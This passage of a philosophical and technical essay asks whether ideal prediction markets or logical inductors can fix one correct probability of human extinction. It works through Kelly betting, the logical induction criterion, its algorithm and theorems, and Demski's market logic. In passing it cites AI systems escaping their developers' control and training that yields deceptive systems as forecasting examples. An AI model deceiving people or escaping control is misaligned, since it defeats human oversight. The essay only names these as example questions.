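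A public rule also has to pass tests, and there is no series of 28 outcomes for extinction. People could test the rule on thousands of other questions, but a rule can do well on elections and epidemics while its extinction price depends on assumptions that none of those questions tested.

### Who starts with the money

A market of Kelly bettors has the same difficulty, because its opening price depends on how much money each bettor starts with. The price of an eruption is 15% if Ann starts with 90% of the money and 55% if Ben does. When similar questions settle often, starting wealth soon stops mattering. If the volcano erupts in two of the next 20 years, Ann ends up with nearly all the money whichever of them started out rich, and the price is then within a hundredth of a percentage point of 10%.

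Suppose Ann thinks the probability of human extinction by 2100 is 10% and Ben thinks it is 60%. The market could let them bet on related questions that settle sooner, such as whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people or an AI system will escape its developers' control. But if they agree about all of those and disagree only about extinction, the settlements leave their relative wealth unchanged, and the extinction price still depends on how much money each of them started with. In practice, people who disagree about extinction usually disagree about some nearer events too, so the settlements would add some information to the price. But success in predicting nearer events is good evidence of judgement about extinction only if the two are closely connected, and traders may disagree about that as well.

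Wealth can also shift between bettors before their bets are settled. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes valuing each bettor's existing bets at the current market price whenever forecasts change. Suppose Ann and Ben have $50 each and have bet on extinction at 35%. Ben then reads something that lowers his credence to 10%, the same as Ann's, and the price falls to 10%. Ann's cash and shares are now worth about $64 and Ben's about $36, although no one has learned whether humanity will survive. This rewards Ann for reaching the market's later opinion first, which is useful if opinions tend to improve, but she gains just as much if Ben was right at first and someone talked him out of it.

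The definition of an ideal market could instead fix the starting shares, but that amounts to choosing a prior. Equal shares make the price depend on how many people hold each view. If two newcomers share Ben's opinion and everyone has the same amount of money, the price rises from 35% to 47.5%. That would be reasonable if the newcomers had reached their opinion independently, but not if they had copied Ben's. The market also cannot give equal shares to all possible strategies, because there are infinitely many and the shares must add up to 1. Using Solomonoff's weights as the starting shares would favour simple strategies, but the price would then depend on the programming language, just as his prior does.

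### Defining the answer or tracking it

Even if everyone agreed on the starting money, it would be unclear whether the price makes an estimate correct or only helps people find the correct one. If all the traders ignored their evidence and settled on 50% for extinction because it sounded cautious, the price would be 50%, even with no fees, no delay and unlimited money. Few people would call that the correct estimate, so the definition has to require traders who respond well to the evidence. But then some responses to the evidence must be better than others before anyone trades, so the market can be a good way to discover the best response but does not create it.

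A trader who took the definition literally would also have trouble deciding what to pay. Her estimate of the probability of extinction would have to be the market price, which depends on what the other traders think, and they have the same problem. Any price would satisfy them if they all expected it. To avoid this circle, they have to judge how likely extinction is from the evidence, without using the definition.

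Peirce's account of truth faces a similar objection. Legg reads him as holding that agreement among inquirers constitutes the truth, although no particular number of people agreeing guarantees it. Critics reply that some facts can never be recovered, such as whether Winston Churchill sneezed exactly twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain day in 1941. Peirce thought it rash to declare any fact undiscoverable. He pointed to the philosopher Auguste Comte, who claimed that nobody could ever know the chemical composition of stars, shortly before the spectroscope began to reveal it. A defender of the ideal market can't give this reply, because the definition allows only the evidence that exists today.

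The comparison with a frictionless plane also fails in an important way. As physicists reduce friction, their results approach a single law of motion, but the price in a market without fees, delays or fear of risk could still settle anywhere between the traders' lowest and highest credences, depending on how the money was initially divided among them.

In 1908, late in his life, Peirce wrote more modestly that what he called truth was the belief everyone would reach by inquiring far enough, but he did not claim that there certainly was such a belief. Similarly, the market proposal is more plausible as the claim that a price is the correct estimate if nearly every reasonable distribution of starting money would lead to about that price. The probability of an asteroid impact probably meets this condition once astronomers have good measurements of the orbit. The probability of extinction from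 AI does not seem to meet it today, because well-informed people still disagree widely and few related questions have settled.

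## How a logical inductor sets its prices

A logical inductor's prices have to withstand every trading strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, whereas an ideal market relies on well-chosen traders. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states this requirement precisely and proves that an algorithm can meet it. The paper's examples come from mathematics rather than extinction.

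### Uncertainty about what one's own knowledge implies

Suppose a computer is about to print either "odd" or "even", and we know exactly what program it runs. We may still be unsure of the output. If the program reports a coin toss that we didn't see, we need an observation to find out, but if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, we can work out the answer by thinking for longer.

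Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it. A coherent person would then have to be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1+1=2, even if she has never calculated it. Someone who sells shares in "the digit is a 7" for 10 cents would also fail de Finetti's test, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy them and be certain of a profit.

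The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the rule until someone proves that A implies B, but that doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. This seemed to support the twin prime conjecture, which is the same claim for a distance of two, but probability theory gave no way to calculate how much more probable the conjecture had become.

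People are uncertain about extinction partly because they haven't observed everything relevant, such as every large asteroid. They also can't work out everything that follows from what they already know, so they need a probability for what further reasoning would show.

### Prices, listed sentences and traders

A logical inductor sets a price from $0 to $1 for every sentence of a formal language on each day n = 1, 2, 3, .... P_n(A) is the price on day n of a share in sentence A. A computer must be able to calculate all these prices.

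A deductive process runs alongside the prices and produces a growing list of established sentences. The list on day n, called D_n, is finite and contains everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Theorems with long proofs appear late, and good prices for them should be high before they appear.

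A trader is a rule that produces an order to buy and sell shares each day. For example, it might buy four shares in "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sell three shares in "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sell one share in an unproved conjecture at 98 cents. This costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Traders have to meet two conditions:

- Each must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it needs to produce its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n^10. A trader that needs 2^n steps doesn't qualify.
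- Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares it buys or sells.

The second condition deals with a paradox. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and everyone should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. But if its orders change continuously with the price, they must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is always a price at which it doesn't trade.

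### Plausible worlds and exploitation

To judge how well a trader is doing, we have to value its shares before we know which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues do this by valuing the shares in every plausible world. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. It can still contain undiscovered contradictions. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π can be both 7 and 8 in a plausible world until the deductive process lists sentences that rule this out.

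A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. The trader that spent $2.47 has a net worth of $4 − $2.47 = $1.53 if "1+1=2" is true and the other two sentences are false. If the conjecture is also true, it owes $1 and its net worth is $0.53. In a plausible world where all the arithmetic is wrong and the conjecture is true, its net worth is −$6.47.

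A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Its net worth on day n in a plausible world W is W(T_1 + … + T_n), where T_i is the trade on day i. A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Exploitation differs from a Dutch book in two ways. First, a Dutch book guarantees a gain, while an exploiting trader needs gains only in *some* plausible worlds, as long as its losses are limited in all of them. Second, those gains must be unlimited, while a single Dutch book may bring in only two cents. A trader could therefore make $5 million from a market that is still a logical inductor.

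### Buying "1+1=2" every day

Suppose a share of "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process first lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9, the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it ever has at risk, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds. On day 10, it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every remaining plausible world, so it is $5 ahead. It gains another 50 cents each day after that, without limit.

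The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot leave the price at 50 cents forever. But the price can stay there for a long time, because the trader's gains are finite on any given day.

### A or B

The trader above profits because the deductive process eventually lists the sentence it bought. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an example in which the process never lists the sentence a trader buys. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. For instance, A could be "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and B its negation. One of the two must hold, but the axioms of Peano arithmetic, if true, prove neither.

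A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5.

| World | Ten shares in A | Ten shares in B | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B false | $10 | $0 | +$5 |
| A false, B true | $0 | $10 | +$5 |
| Both true | $10 | $10 | +$15 |
| Both false | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process lists "A or B", the world in the last row is no longer plausible. The shares are then worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, although the process will never show which sentence is true. If the trader can keep buying at these prices, it exploits the market. In an ordinary prediction market, neither contract would ever pay out.

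Logical inductors are interesting for extinction because the criterion can constrain the price of a sentence that nobody ever settles, though it may do so only loosely. The trade shows that 20 cents and 30 cents are too low together, but not which one is too low. If A and B can't both be true, their prices must approach a total of $1, but the trade would be equally unprofitable at 20 and 80 cents or at 70 and 30.

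### How the algorithm finds the prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and all of them can react to the prices, so it isn't obvious that any algorithm can avoid being exploited. Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a single trader, which might order 10 × (0.4 − p) shares in a sentence when the price is p dollars. It would buy one share at 30 cents, sell one at 50 cents and do nothing at 40 cents, so the algorithm sets the price at 40 cents.

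Setting prices is harder when a trader deals in many sentences at once, because its order for one may depend on the prices of the others. The solution uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Since the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, the rule is continuous too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. A computer may not be able to find these prices exactly, but it can search through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, that adds up to no more than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + …, or $1.

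The computer then combines all the efficient traders into one. It can list them by going through every pairing of a program with a time limit and ignoring any order the program doesn't finish in time. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever it could otherwise lose more than its budget in a plausible world. In the combined order, the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^−(k+b), so the copy of trader 3 with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/32. Only the first n traders take part on day n, so the computer never has to handle infinitely many.

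With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. Suppose trader 3 could exploit the market while never losing as much as $2. Then its copy with that budget would have unlimited gains. The combined trader would receive 1/32 of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its gains would be unlimited too. But this is impossible, because the algorithm chooses each day's prices so that the combined trader gains at most $1 in total. The same argument applies to every efficient trader, so none can exploit the market, and the algorithm that repeats these steps every day is a logical inductor.

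The weights work much like the starting money in a market of Kelly bettors, and they depend on the arbitrary order in which someone lists the traders. Unlike a Kelly bettor, a trader here doesn't need a credence in what it bets on. It might simply compare the price of A with the price of "not not A", buy the cheaper one and sell the other. If the prices differ, it gains in every world without any information about what A means. Many simple traders can each correct one kind of inconsistency.

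This algorithm is far too slow to produce a real estimate. Its prices would also come without reasons. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that how the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent. That would disappoint anyone who, like Masrani and Chugg, thinks the explanation behind a number is more useful than the number.

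### Convergence and coherence

The main results hold for every logical inductor, not just the one this algorithm produces. The first is that the price of each sentence A, P_n(A), converges to a limit, P_∞(A), as n grows.

To see why, suppose that the price of A falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy one share when the price is low and sell it when the price is high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. To keep its orders continuous, it can start buying fractions of a share at 45 cents and selling them at 55 cents, which still leaves at least 10 cents per round. It never holds more than one share, so its possible losses stay small while its gains grow without limit. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first round, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third would have no bound on its possible losses, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

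The second result is that the limit prices are coherent. Let Γ be the theory whose consequences the deductive process gradually reveals. Then:

- If Γ proves A, P_∞(A) = 1.
- If Γ proves that A is false, P_∞(A) = 0.
- If Γ proves that A and B are not both true, P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B).

The proof uses trades like those above. Suppose A and B can't both be true and their limit prices are 20 and 30 cents, but "A or B" has a limit price of 60 cents. Once the prices are close to their limits and the deductive process has ruled out worlds where both are true, a trader can sell a share of "A or B" for about 60 cents and buy one share each of A and B for about 50 cents in total. In every plausible world, the two shares it bought pay exactly what it owes on the one it sold, so it keeps about 10 cents and can repeat the trade the next day.

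The limit prices therefore pass de Finetti's test, but prices on a particular day may not. A logical inductor becomes coherent over time, as it must to allow for a reasoner who hasn't yet seen all the implications of her knowledge.

### Patterns, frequencies and calibration

Prices could converge and be coherent in the limit even if an algorithm left every sentence at zero until the deductive process listed it. Other results show that a logical inductor does much better, because it can give theorems high prices before the deductive process lists them. If A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on are theorems that a computer can write down efficiently, then P_n(A_n) → 1. This means the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is.

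Suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program would still prove the sentence "On input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" for each n. For large enough n, the price of the nth sentence will be close to $1 by day n, perhaps millions of days before the run would finish. The prices of the three possible outputs will also add up to about $1, even while nobody can tell which one is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

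When there is no pattern to find, prices approach the right frequency. Take a series of digits so far along in π that nobody can calculate them in time, and let A_n be the claim that the nth of these digits is a 7. If the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient rule can pick out an infinite group of them in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, then P_n(A_n) → 0.1. If prices kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy at those times and gain about 2 cents per share on average. The price of each A_n still moves to $0 or $1 once the deductive process reveals the digit.

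Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. This holds for any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences A_n, meaning that Γ proves each one true or false. If infinitely many A_n have a price between a and b on day n, and the fraction of these that are true converges, its limit is between a and b. For example, if infinitely many are priced at about 80 cents and the fraction converges, about 80% of them are true.

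The fraction of sentences that are true may never converge if the sentences are strongly correlated. Suppose they come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Each group uses a different unpredictable digit of π, and every sentence in it is the claim that this digit is even. The right price for each sentence is about 50 cents. But if the group of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next 10,000 are false, that fraction falls to 10% or less. The theorem then guarantees only that the fraction will keep returning close to 50%. Forecasts about AI could be hard to grade for a similar reason if many depend on the same fact.

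If the A_n form an efficiently computable series, the price of A_n on day n is eventually close to the inductor's estimate, on that day, of A_n's price on a specified later day. If a price were predictably going to rise, traders could profit by buying early, and their purchases would make it rise sooner.

### Sentences that no proof will settle

If Γ can neither prove nor refute a sentence A, the limit price P_∞(A) is strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

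Suppose that the price of such a sentence sank towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it held would keep growing without limit. Because Γ doesn't refute A, there is always a plausible world in which A is true and all those shares are worth $1 each. The trader's possible gains are therefore unlimited, so it exploits the market.

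The definition counts this trader's gains even though the trader may never receive anything and A may be false. This makes the criterion stricter than de Finetti's, which lets a person give zero probability to something possible and still be coherent.

A related theorem gives a lower limit for the price. If Γ doesn't refute A, then P_∞(A) ≥ C × 2^−κ(A), where κ(A) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs A. Simple sentences therefore have a higher minimum price than complicated ones, much as in Solomonoff's prior. C is the same positive number for every sentence, but the theorem doesn't give its value, so it guarantees no particular minimum for a sentence such as "humans will be extinct by 2100".

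Logical inductors also allow conditional prices. The price of A given B is P_n(A | B) = P_n(A and B)/P_n(B), capped at $1 because early prices can be incoherent. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs only 1 cent, the formula without the cap would give a probability of 1,200%. The conditional prices still form a logical inductor for Γ with B added, so all the theorems apply to them too.

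These results don't establish how long to wait. No computable rule can give a day by which the price of each provable sentence will have come within a chosen distance of $1. Anyone with such a rule could determine whether a sentence was provable by checking whether its price had come close enough to $1 by the given day, since non-dogmatism keeps the price of an unprovable sentence away from $1. Logicians have shown that no algorithm can determine provability in theories as rich as Peano arithmetic. The theorems also concern infinitely many days, and a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many of them.

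### Adding observations

Arithmetic can't settle whether humans will be extinct by 2100, so a logical inductor needs a way to use evidence about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic sentences don't have to be mathematical. They could be statements about the bits in a webcam image, with the deductive process listing each bit once the camera has recorded it. Traders that find a pattern in the images will then profit until the prices reflect it. The same market can include mathematical sentences, so it can handle uncertainty about both mathematics and the world.

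Another way is to condition prices on observations. If the language contains sentences about future observations that Γ doesn't mention, the limit price of any finite series of observations is at least some fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives it. Conditioning the limit prices on the observations made so far can then give forecasts that improve with experience in much the same way as those of Solomonoff's ideal reasoner.

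Garrabrant and colleagues only sketch the webcam idea. Their formal definition requires a list that a computer could generate by itself, and a camera's output may not meet that requirement. This is a small problem for the algorithm, which only needs to read each day's list, so someone could type in new observations every morning.

For a logical inductor to price claims about extinction, its deductive process would have to list facts such as earthquake readings, infection counts and the results of AI safety tests, along with sentences that connect these facts with extinction. It needs the connecting sentences because plausible worlds only have to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A report that a shop sold bread in 2101 doesn't by itself rule out a world in which everyone died in 2100. To rule that world out, the list must also contain a sentence such as "if a shop sold bread in 2101,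 someone was alive in 2101", and perhaps "if someone was alive in 2101, humans were not extinct by 2100".

Such connections can constrain the price of extinction long before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the deductive process lists the sentence "if humans go extinct by 2100, the cause will be AI, a pandemic or something else". A share in extinction costs 10 cents, while shares in extinction from AI, from a pandemic and from something else cost 3, 2 and 1 cents. A trader can sell the extinction share for 10 cents and buy one of each of the others for a total of 6 cents. In every plausible world where the trader owes $1 on extinction, at least one of the shares it bought is worth $1, so it gains at least 4 cents whether or not humans go extinct. As in the A-or-B example, these trades make the prices consistent but don't show whether extinction should cost 6 cents, 10 cents or something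 else.

### Market logic without fixed rules of logic

All these trades rely on classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. In *Market Logic I* (2025), Abram Demski argues that logical inductors approximate classical probability only because their definition has classical logic built in. An earlier draft of the theory built it in through explicit rules of exchange. If a share in S cost 50 cents and a share in "not S" cost 45, a trader could buy one of each for 95 cents and exchange the pair for $1, which pushed the two prices towards a total of $1. Demski concludes that logical induction gives no independent reason to accept classical logic or classical probability.

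He reports that another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that "S or not S" always holds. There, the prices of S and "not S" don't have to add up to $1, but conditioning on "S or not S" restores classical probabilities. This makes little difference for human extinction by a fixed date, since almost everyone would agree that it either happens or doesn't. It could matter more for existential catastrophe, because there may be no definite answer to whether humanity has lost "most of its potential".

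Demski's own proposal is a market that doesn't assume any particular logic. Traders can buy and sell any goods priced from $0 to $1, and anyone who sells a share she doesn't own must set aside $1 in case its price rises that far. He looks for the logic in the trades. Someone should always be willing to swap a ticket that pays if tomorrow is rainy with a cloudy morning for one that pays if tomorrow is rainy, because the second pays whenever the first does. Trades that can never lose money therefore correspond to logical implications. In *Market Logic II*, he considers which trades a "very helpful" market-maker would allow. Both posts are sketches, and Demski says in the first that he has not defined everything completely.

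Demski's market also treats wealth and evidence differently. A trader's net worth depends on current prices, not on plausible worlds, so she can grow richer by predicting how prices will move even if nobody ever learns whether a claim is true. New evidence arrives when someone outside the market fixes the price of a good. But Demski notes that a sufficiently rich trader could have the same effect by countering every order that would move the price. Nothing inside the market would then distinguish an established fact from a price held in place by a rich trader. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by keeping the deductive process separate from the traders, but their prices then depend on which sentences someone has chosen to list as established.

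## Whether a logical inductor gives one correct estimate of extinction today

The choice of sentences to list also determines what a logical inductor's limit price measures. Suppose someone adds each day's news to the list until the end of 2100. Once the list shows whether anyone is still alive, the price of "humans will be extinct by 2100" goes to $0 or $1. That limit price shows whether humans went extinct, but it isn't an estimate of today's risk, because if humanity survives, the limit is $0 however great the danger was in 2026.

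### Thinking without new evidence

To get an estimate for today, we can stop adding observations. The list then starts with everything people have observed so far and grows only as the deductive process works out more of what follows from those observations and from mathematics. The inductor's "days" are then steps in a calculation, and a fast computer might run many of them in a second. Freezing the evidence also avoids the difficulty with a camera's output, because a computer can generate a finite record and its consequences by itself.

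Today's evidence is consistent with both extinction and survival, so the non-dogmatism theorem puts the frozen limit price strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this makes it easy to condition the prices on events nobody has observed yet, whereas conditioning can go wrong if a price is stuck at $0 or $1.

The frozen limit price is an average of the answers that later observations could give. If it is 8 cents, the inductor gives a weight of 8% to futures in which the price ends at $1 and 92% to futures in which it ends at $0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit prices spread a total probability of 1 over all complete worlds consistent with the list, so the frozen limit price of extinction is the total probability of the worlds in which humans die out by 2100.

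Only this frozen limit could define a correct estimate for today. It also improves on the ideal market because it doesn't require assuming that the traders reason well. If today's knowledge implies that a certain way of training AI always produces deceptive systems, the limit prices will reflect this, however long the derivation is. But many different limit prices satisfy the criterion, so it doesn't determine a single correct estimate.

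### A market with one sentence

The simplest example is a market with only one basic sentence, "humans will be extinct by 2100", which the list never settles. Suppose its price stays at p dollars forever. A trader that has bought s shares gains s(1 − p) if the sentence is true and loses sp if it is false. A trader that has sold s shares gains sp if it is false and loses s(1 − p) if it is true.

A trader exploits the market only if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. At price p, a buyer that can lose at most $1 can hold at most 1/p shares, and a seller with the same limit can sell at most 1/(1 − p).

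| Constant price | Most a buyer can gain | Most a seller can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $99 | 1 cent |
| 10 cents | $9 | 11 cents |
| 60 cents | 67 cents | $1.50 |
| 99 cents | 1 cent | $99 |

Raising the loss limit to $1,000 makes every gain in the table 1,000 times larger but still finite, so no trader can exploit any of these prices. A trader could buy unlimited shares at $0, or sell unlimited shares at $1, without risking anything. The criterion excludes only those two prices, so 1% and 90% both pass, as they do under de Finetti's test.

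The trader that bought "1+1=2" at 50 cents did better because the list eventually confirmed its purchases, which let it buy more without putting more money at risk. Here nothing ever confirms a purchase, so every extra share adds to the possible loss.

The price can also respond to evidence and still be arbitrary. Suppose it stays at p until the list contains the sentence or its negation, and then moves to $1 or $0. Traders can gain only during the finitely many days before the list settles the question, so the rule works for any p between 0 and 1.

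### Prices on any particular day

A real calculation has to stop after finitely many days, and the logical induction criterion allows any price on the day it stops. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed in any computable way on finitely many days. Their example sets every price to zero on day 23.

To see why, suppose a trader could exploit the market with the ruined prices. It trades a finite number of shares on day 23, and the ruined price of each share differs from the original by at most $1, so the change affects its net worth by only a finite amount. Its later orders may depend on the ruined prices, but we can write those prices into the program of a second trader, which then places the same orders in the original market. The second trader would exploit the original market, which is impossible.

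A logical inductor can therefore be certain of statements that nobody has proved. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it might prematurely conclude that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. The non-dogmatism theorem guarantees only that it won't stay certain. Similarly, an inductor's price for extinction could be 99 cents for the first trillion steps and then fall to 3 cents.

The starting price depends on the construction. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* prices any sentence it hasn't reached yet at $0. The post *What are Universal Inductors Again* describes a construction that treats every basic claim the traders haven't yet considered as a coin toss. That gives extinction an initial price of 50 cents if it is one basic claim, or 25 cents if the language expresses it as two basic claims that must both be true. None of these starting prices violates the logical induction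 criterion.

Running the calculation for long enough brings the price close to its limit, but there is no computable rule for how long is enough, even for provable sentences. The price of extinction might stay near 8 cents for a trillion steps and then rise to 40 cents when the deductive process completes a long derivation. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect an inductor that calculates each day's prices faster to need more days to approach its limits. So even if there were only one limit price, we could compute a price and not know how close it was to that limit.

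### Links to other sentences

A defender of logical induction can object that a market with one sentence leaves out what makes the theory interesting, which is that every sentence in a rich language is connected to many others. Garrabrant and colleagues prove theorems about long series of sentences partly because a single sentence belongs to many such series. For example, the claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to one series with claims about its output on other inputs, and to another with claims about other possible outputs on 32.

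"Logical Induction" gives another example, in which sentences come in groups of seven and exactly three in each group are true. A logical inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3, even while it can't identify the three true sentences. If the deductive process then refutes one of the seven, its price falls to zero and the others must rise to keep the total near $3. Prices for extinction face similar constraints. For example, "extinct by 2090" should not cost more than "extinct by 2100".

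Another defence is to require a stronger kind of inductor. The post *Universal Inductors* describes one that starts with no evidence and gives probabilities to infinite strings of zeros and ones. Each position stands for a basic claim. For example, position 500 might be 1 if humans are extinct by 2100 and 0 if not. To use today's evidence, we condition on the positions that represent it, so one universal inductor can work with any consistent body of evidence. Its prices also obey the rules of probability at every step, not only in the limit.

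Neither defence narrows the range of probabilities that an inductor can give extinction. Suppose a universal inductor gives extinction a probability of 10% on today's evidence. We can make another inductor by multiplying the weight of every world in which humans go extinct by nine and rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. The multiplication raises extinction's total weight from 0.1 to 0.9, which equals survival's, so the new inductor gives extinction a probability of 50%.

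No trader can exploit the new prices unless some trader could already exploit the old ones. For example, a trader that buys one share in extinction at the new price of 50 cents gains 50 cents if humans go extinct and loses 50 cents if they don't. At the old price of 10 cents, another trader could buy five shares for the same 50 cents. It would gain $4.50 if humans go extinct, nine times as much as the first trader, and lose the same 50 cents if they don't.

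Every trade at the new prices, in any sentence, has a counterpart at the old prices with this property. If a trader had limited losses and unlimited gains at the new prices, its counterpart would have them at the old prices too. That can't happen because the old prices belong to a logical inductor, so the new prices must also form a logical inductor.

Any positive fraction or whole number would work in place of nine. Multiplying by 81 gives extinction a price of 90 cents, and dividing by 11 gives 1 cent. We can get as close as we like to any price between $0 and $1. The theorem that simple sentences have a higher minimum price doesn't prevent this, because its constant can differ between inductors.

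The links between claims still constrain their prices. If the old price of 10 cents consisted of 6 cents for extinction from AI, 3 cents for a pandemic and 1 cent for everything else, the new prices are 30, 15 and 5 cents, which add up to 50. Anyone who accepts the three smaller prices has to accept the total. But the links only determine the total from the prices of other unsettled claims, and those are as open to dispute as the price of extinction.

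All these inductors also agree, in the limit, about everything that today's evidence settles. Suppose a computer could simulate a billion civilisations that build advanced AI, and 30% of them died out. Every inductor would eventually get the right answer for each simulated civilisation. They could still disagree about ours, unless the list also contained a sentence that connected the simulations to the real world closely enough to decide whether we go extinct.

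A record of successful forecasts wouldn't settle the disagreement either. The inductor at 50% gives any series of observations between five-ninths and five times the probability that the inductor at 10% gives it. News about elections, epidemics and AI accidents can therefore never favour the inductor at 10% by more than a factor of 1.8. The factor would reach 1.8 if people were still alive in 2101, because the inductor at 10% gave survival a probability of 90% and the other gave it 50%.

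*Universal Inductors* leaves open whether any two universal inductors stay within some fixed factor of each other in this way. If they do, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that they will almost surely come to agree as observations accumulate indefinitely. They could still disagree today, as the inductors at 10% and 50% do even though they stay within a fixed factor of each other.

### Choosing among inductors

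Requiring protection against more powerful traders does not determine a single price. The rule that a trader's computing time may grow only as a fixed power of n is somewhat arbitrary, and we could allow exponential growth instead. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* states that an ordinary logical inductor already contains one that withstands these stronger traders. Its prices are the ordinary inductor's prices on certain days, which get further and further apart. Skipping days doesn't change the limit of a price, so every limit price possible with the weaker traders is also possible with the stronger ones.

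Averaging several inductors as a compromise may not produce a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample with two inductors for ordinary arithmetic, one of which cannot be exploited even by traders with much more computing time. For a particular series of sentences, the weaker inductor's prices approach 50 cents, while the stronger inductor's approach the right answers, $0 or $1. The average price is then close to 25 cents for false sentences and 75 cents for true ones. A trader can gain about 25 cents each time by selling at 25 cents and buying at 75 cents. Even when an average satisfies the criterion, someone has to choose each inductor's weight, which is another way of choosing a prior.

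We could also agree to use the algorithm in *Logical Induction*, but it would produce a single limit price only after someone had fixed the order in which it lists traders and the order in which it searches through possible prices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave both orders open. Nothing about extinction favours one order over another, just as nothing about it favoured one of Solomonoff's programming languages.

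A frozen limit price is therefore best understood as the result of starting from a particular prior and working out everything the evidence implies. This still improves greatly on an ordinary opinion, because it removes every disagreement that comes from not having thought for long enough. How much disagreement remains depends on the evidence. If one inductor gives an asteroid impact a probability of 0.004% and a second gives it odds nine times as high, the second's probability is 0.036%, and the difference would change few decisions. For extinction from AI, the same ninefold difference in odds could separate 10% from 50%.

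### Worlds without survivors

An ordinary share in extinction could never pay out, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Logical induction avoids this problem because its criterion uses the value of a trader's shares in every plausible world, and a share in extinction counts as $1 in a world where everyone has died.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce exploitation by imagining a person who must buy and sell shares at the listed prices, and pay $1 for each share once the deductive process lists its sentence. They call this story incomplete because in cases like the A-or-B trade, no share ever pays out. The formal definition uses only the value of shares in plausible worlds. The traders are programs that produce orders, so no payment is needed to motivate them.

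Counting worlds without survivors greatly affects the price of a share in extinction. Suppose the definition counted only worlds in which someone was alive in 2101 to collect. A trader could sell a share every day for 10 cents and keep the money in every world that counted. Its gains would grow without limit while it risked nothing, so the price would have to fall to zero, however great the danger was.

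Counting every plausible world is reasonable in a definition, because a probability of extinction should depend on whether people will die out, not on whether anyone could profit from a bet on it. Ramsey and de Finetti similarly saw a Dutch book as a sign of inconsistent opinions, whether or not anybody loses money. But the definition assumes the payment problem away. Human traders can't spend money in a world where they are dead, so the theorem gives them no reason to move a real market's price towards an inductor's.

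A logical inductor is also different from a machine that calculates its prices. The inductor is an infinite mathematical sequence, so nobody's death can interrupt it. The machine needs electricity and repairs, and if its operators die, it will eventually stop after printing only finitely many prices. Since any finite set of prices can belong to a logical inductor, the criterion wouldn't have ruled out anything the machine printed.

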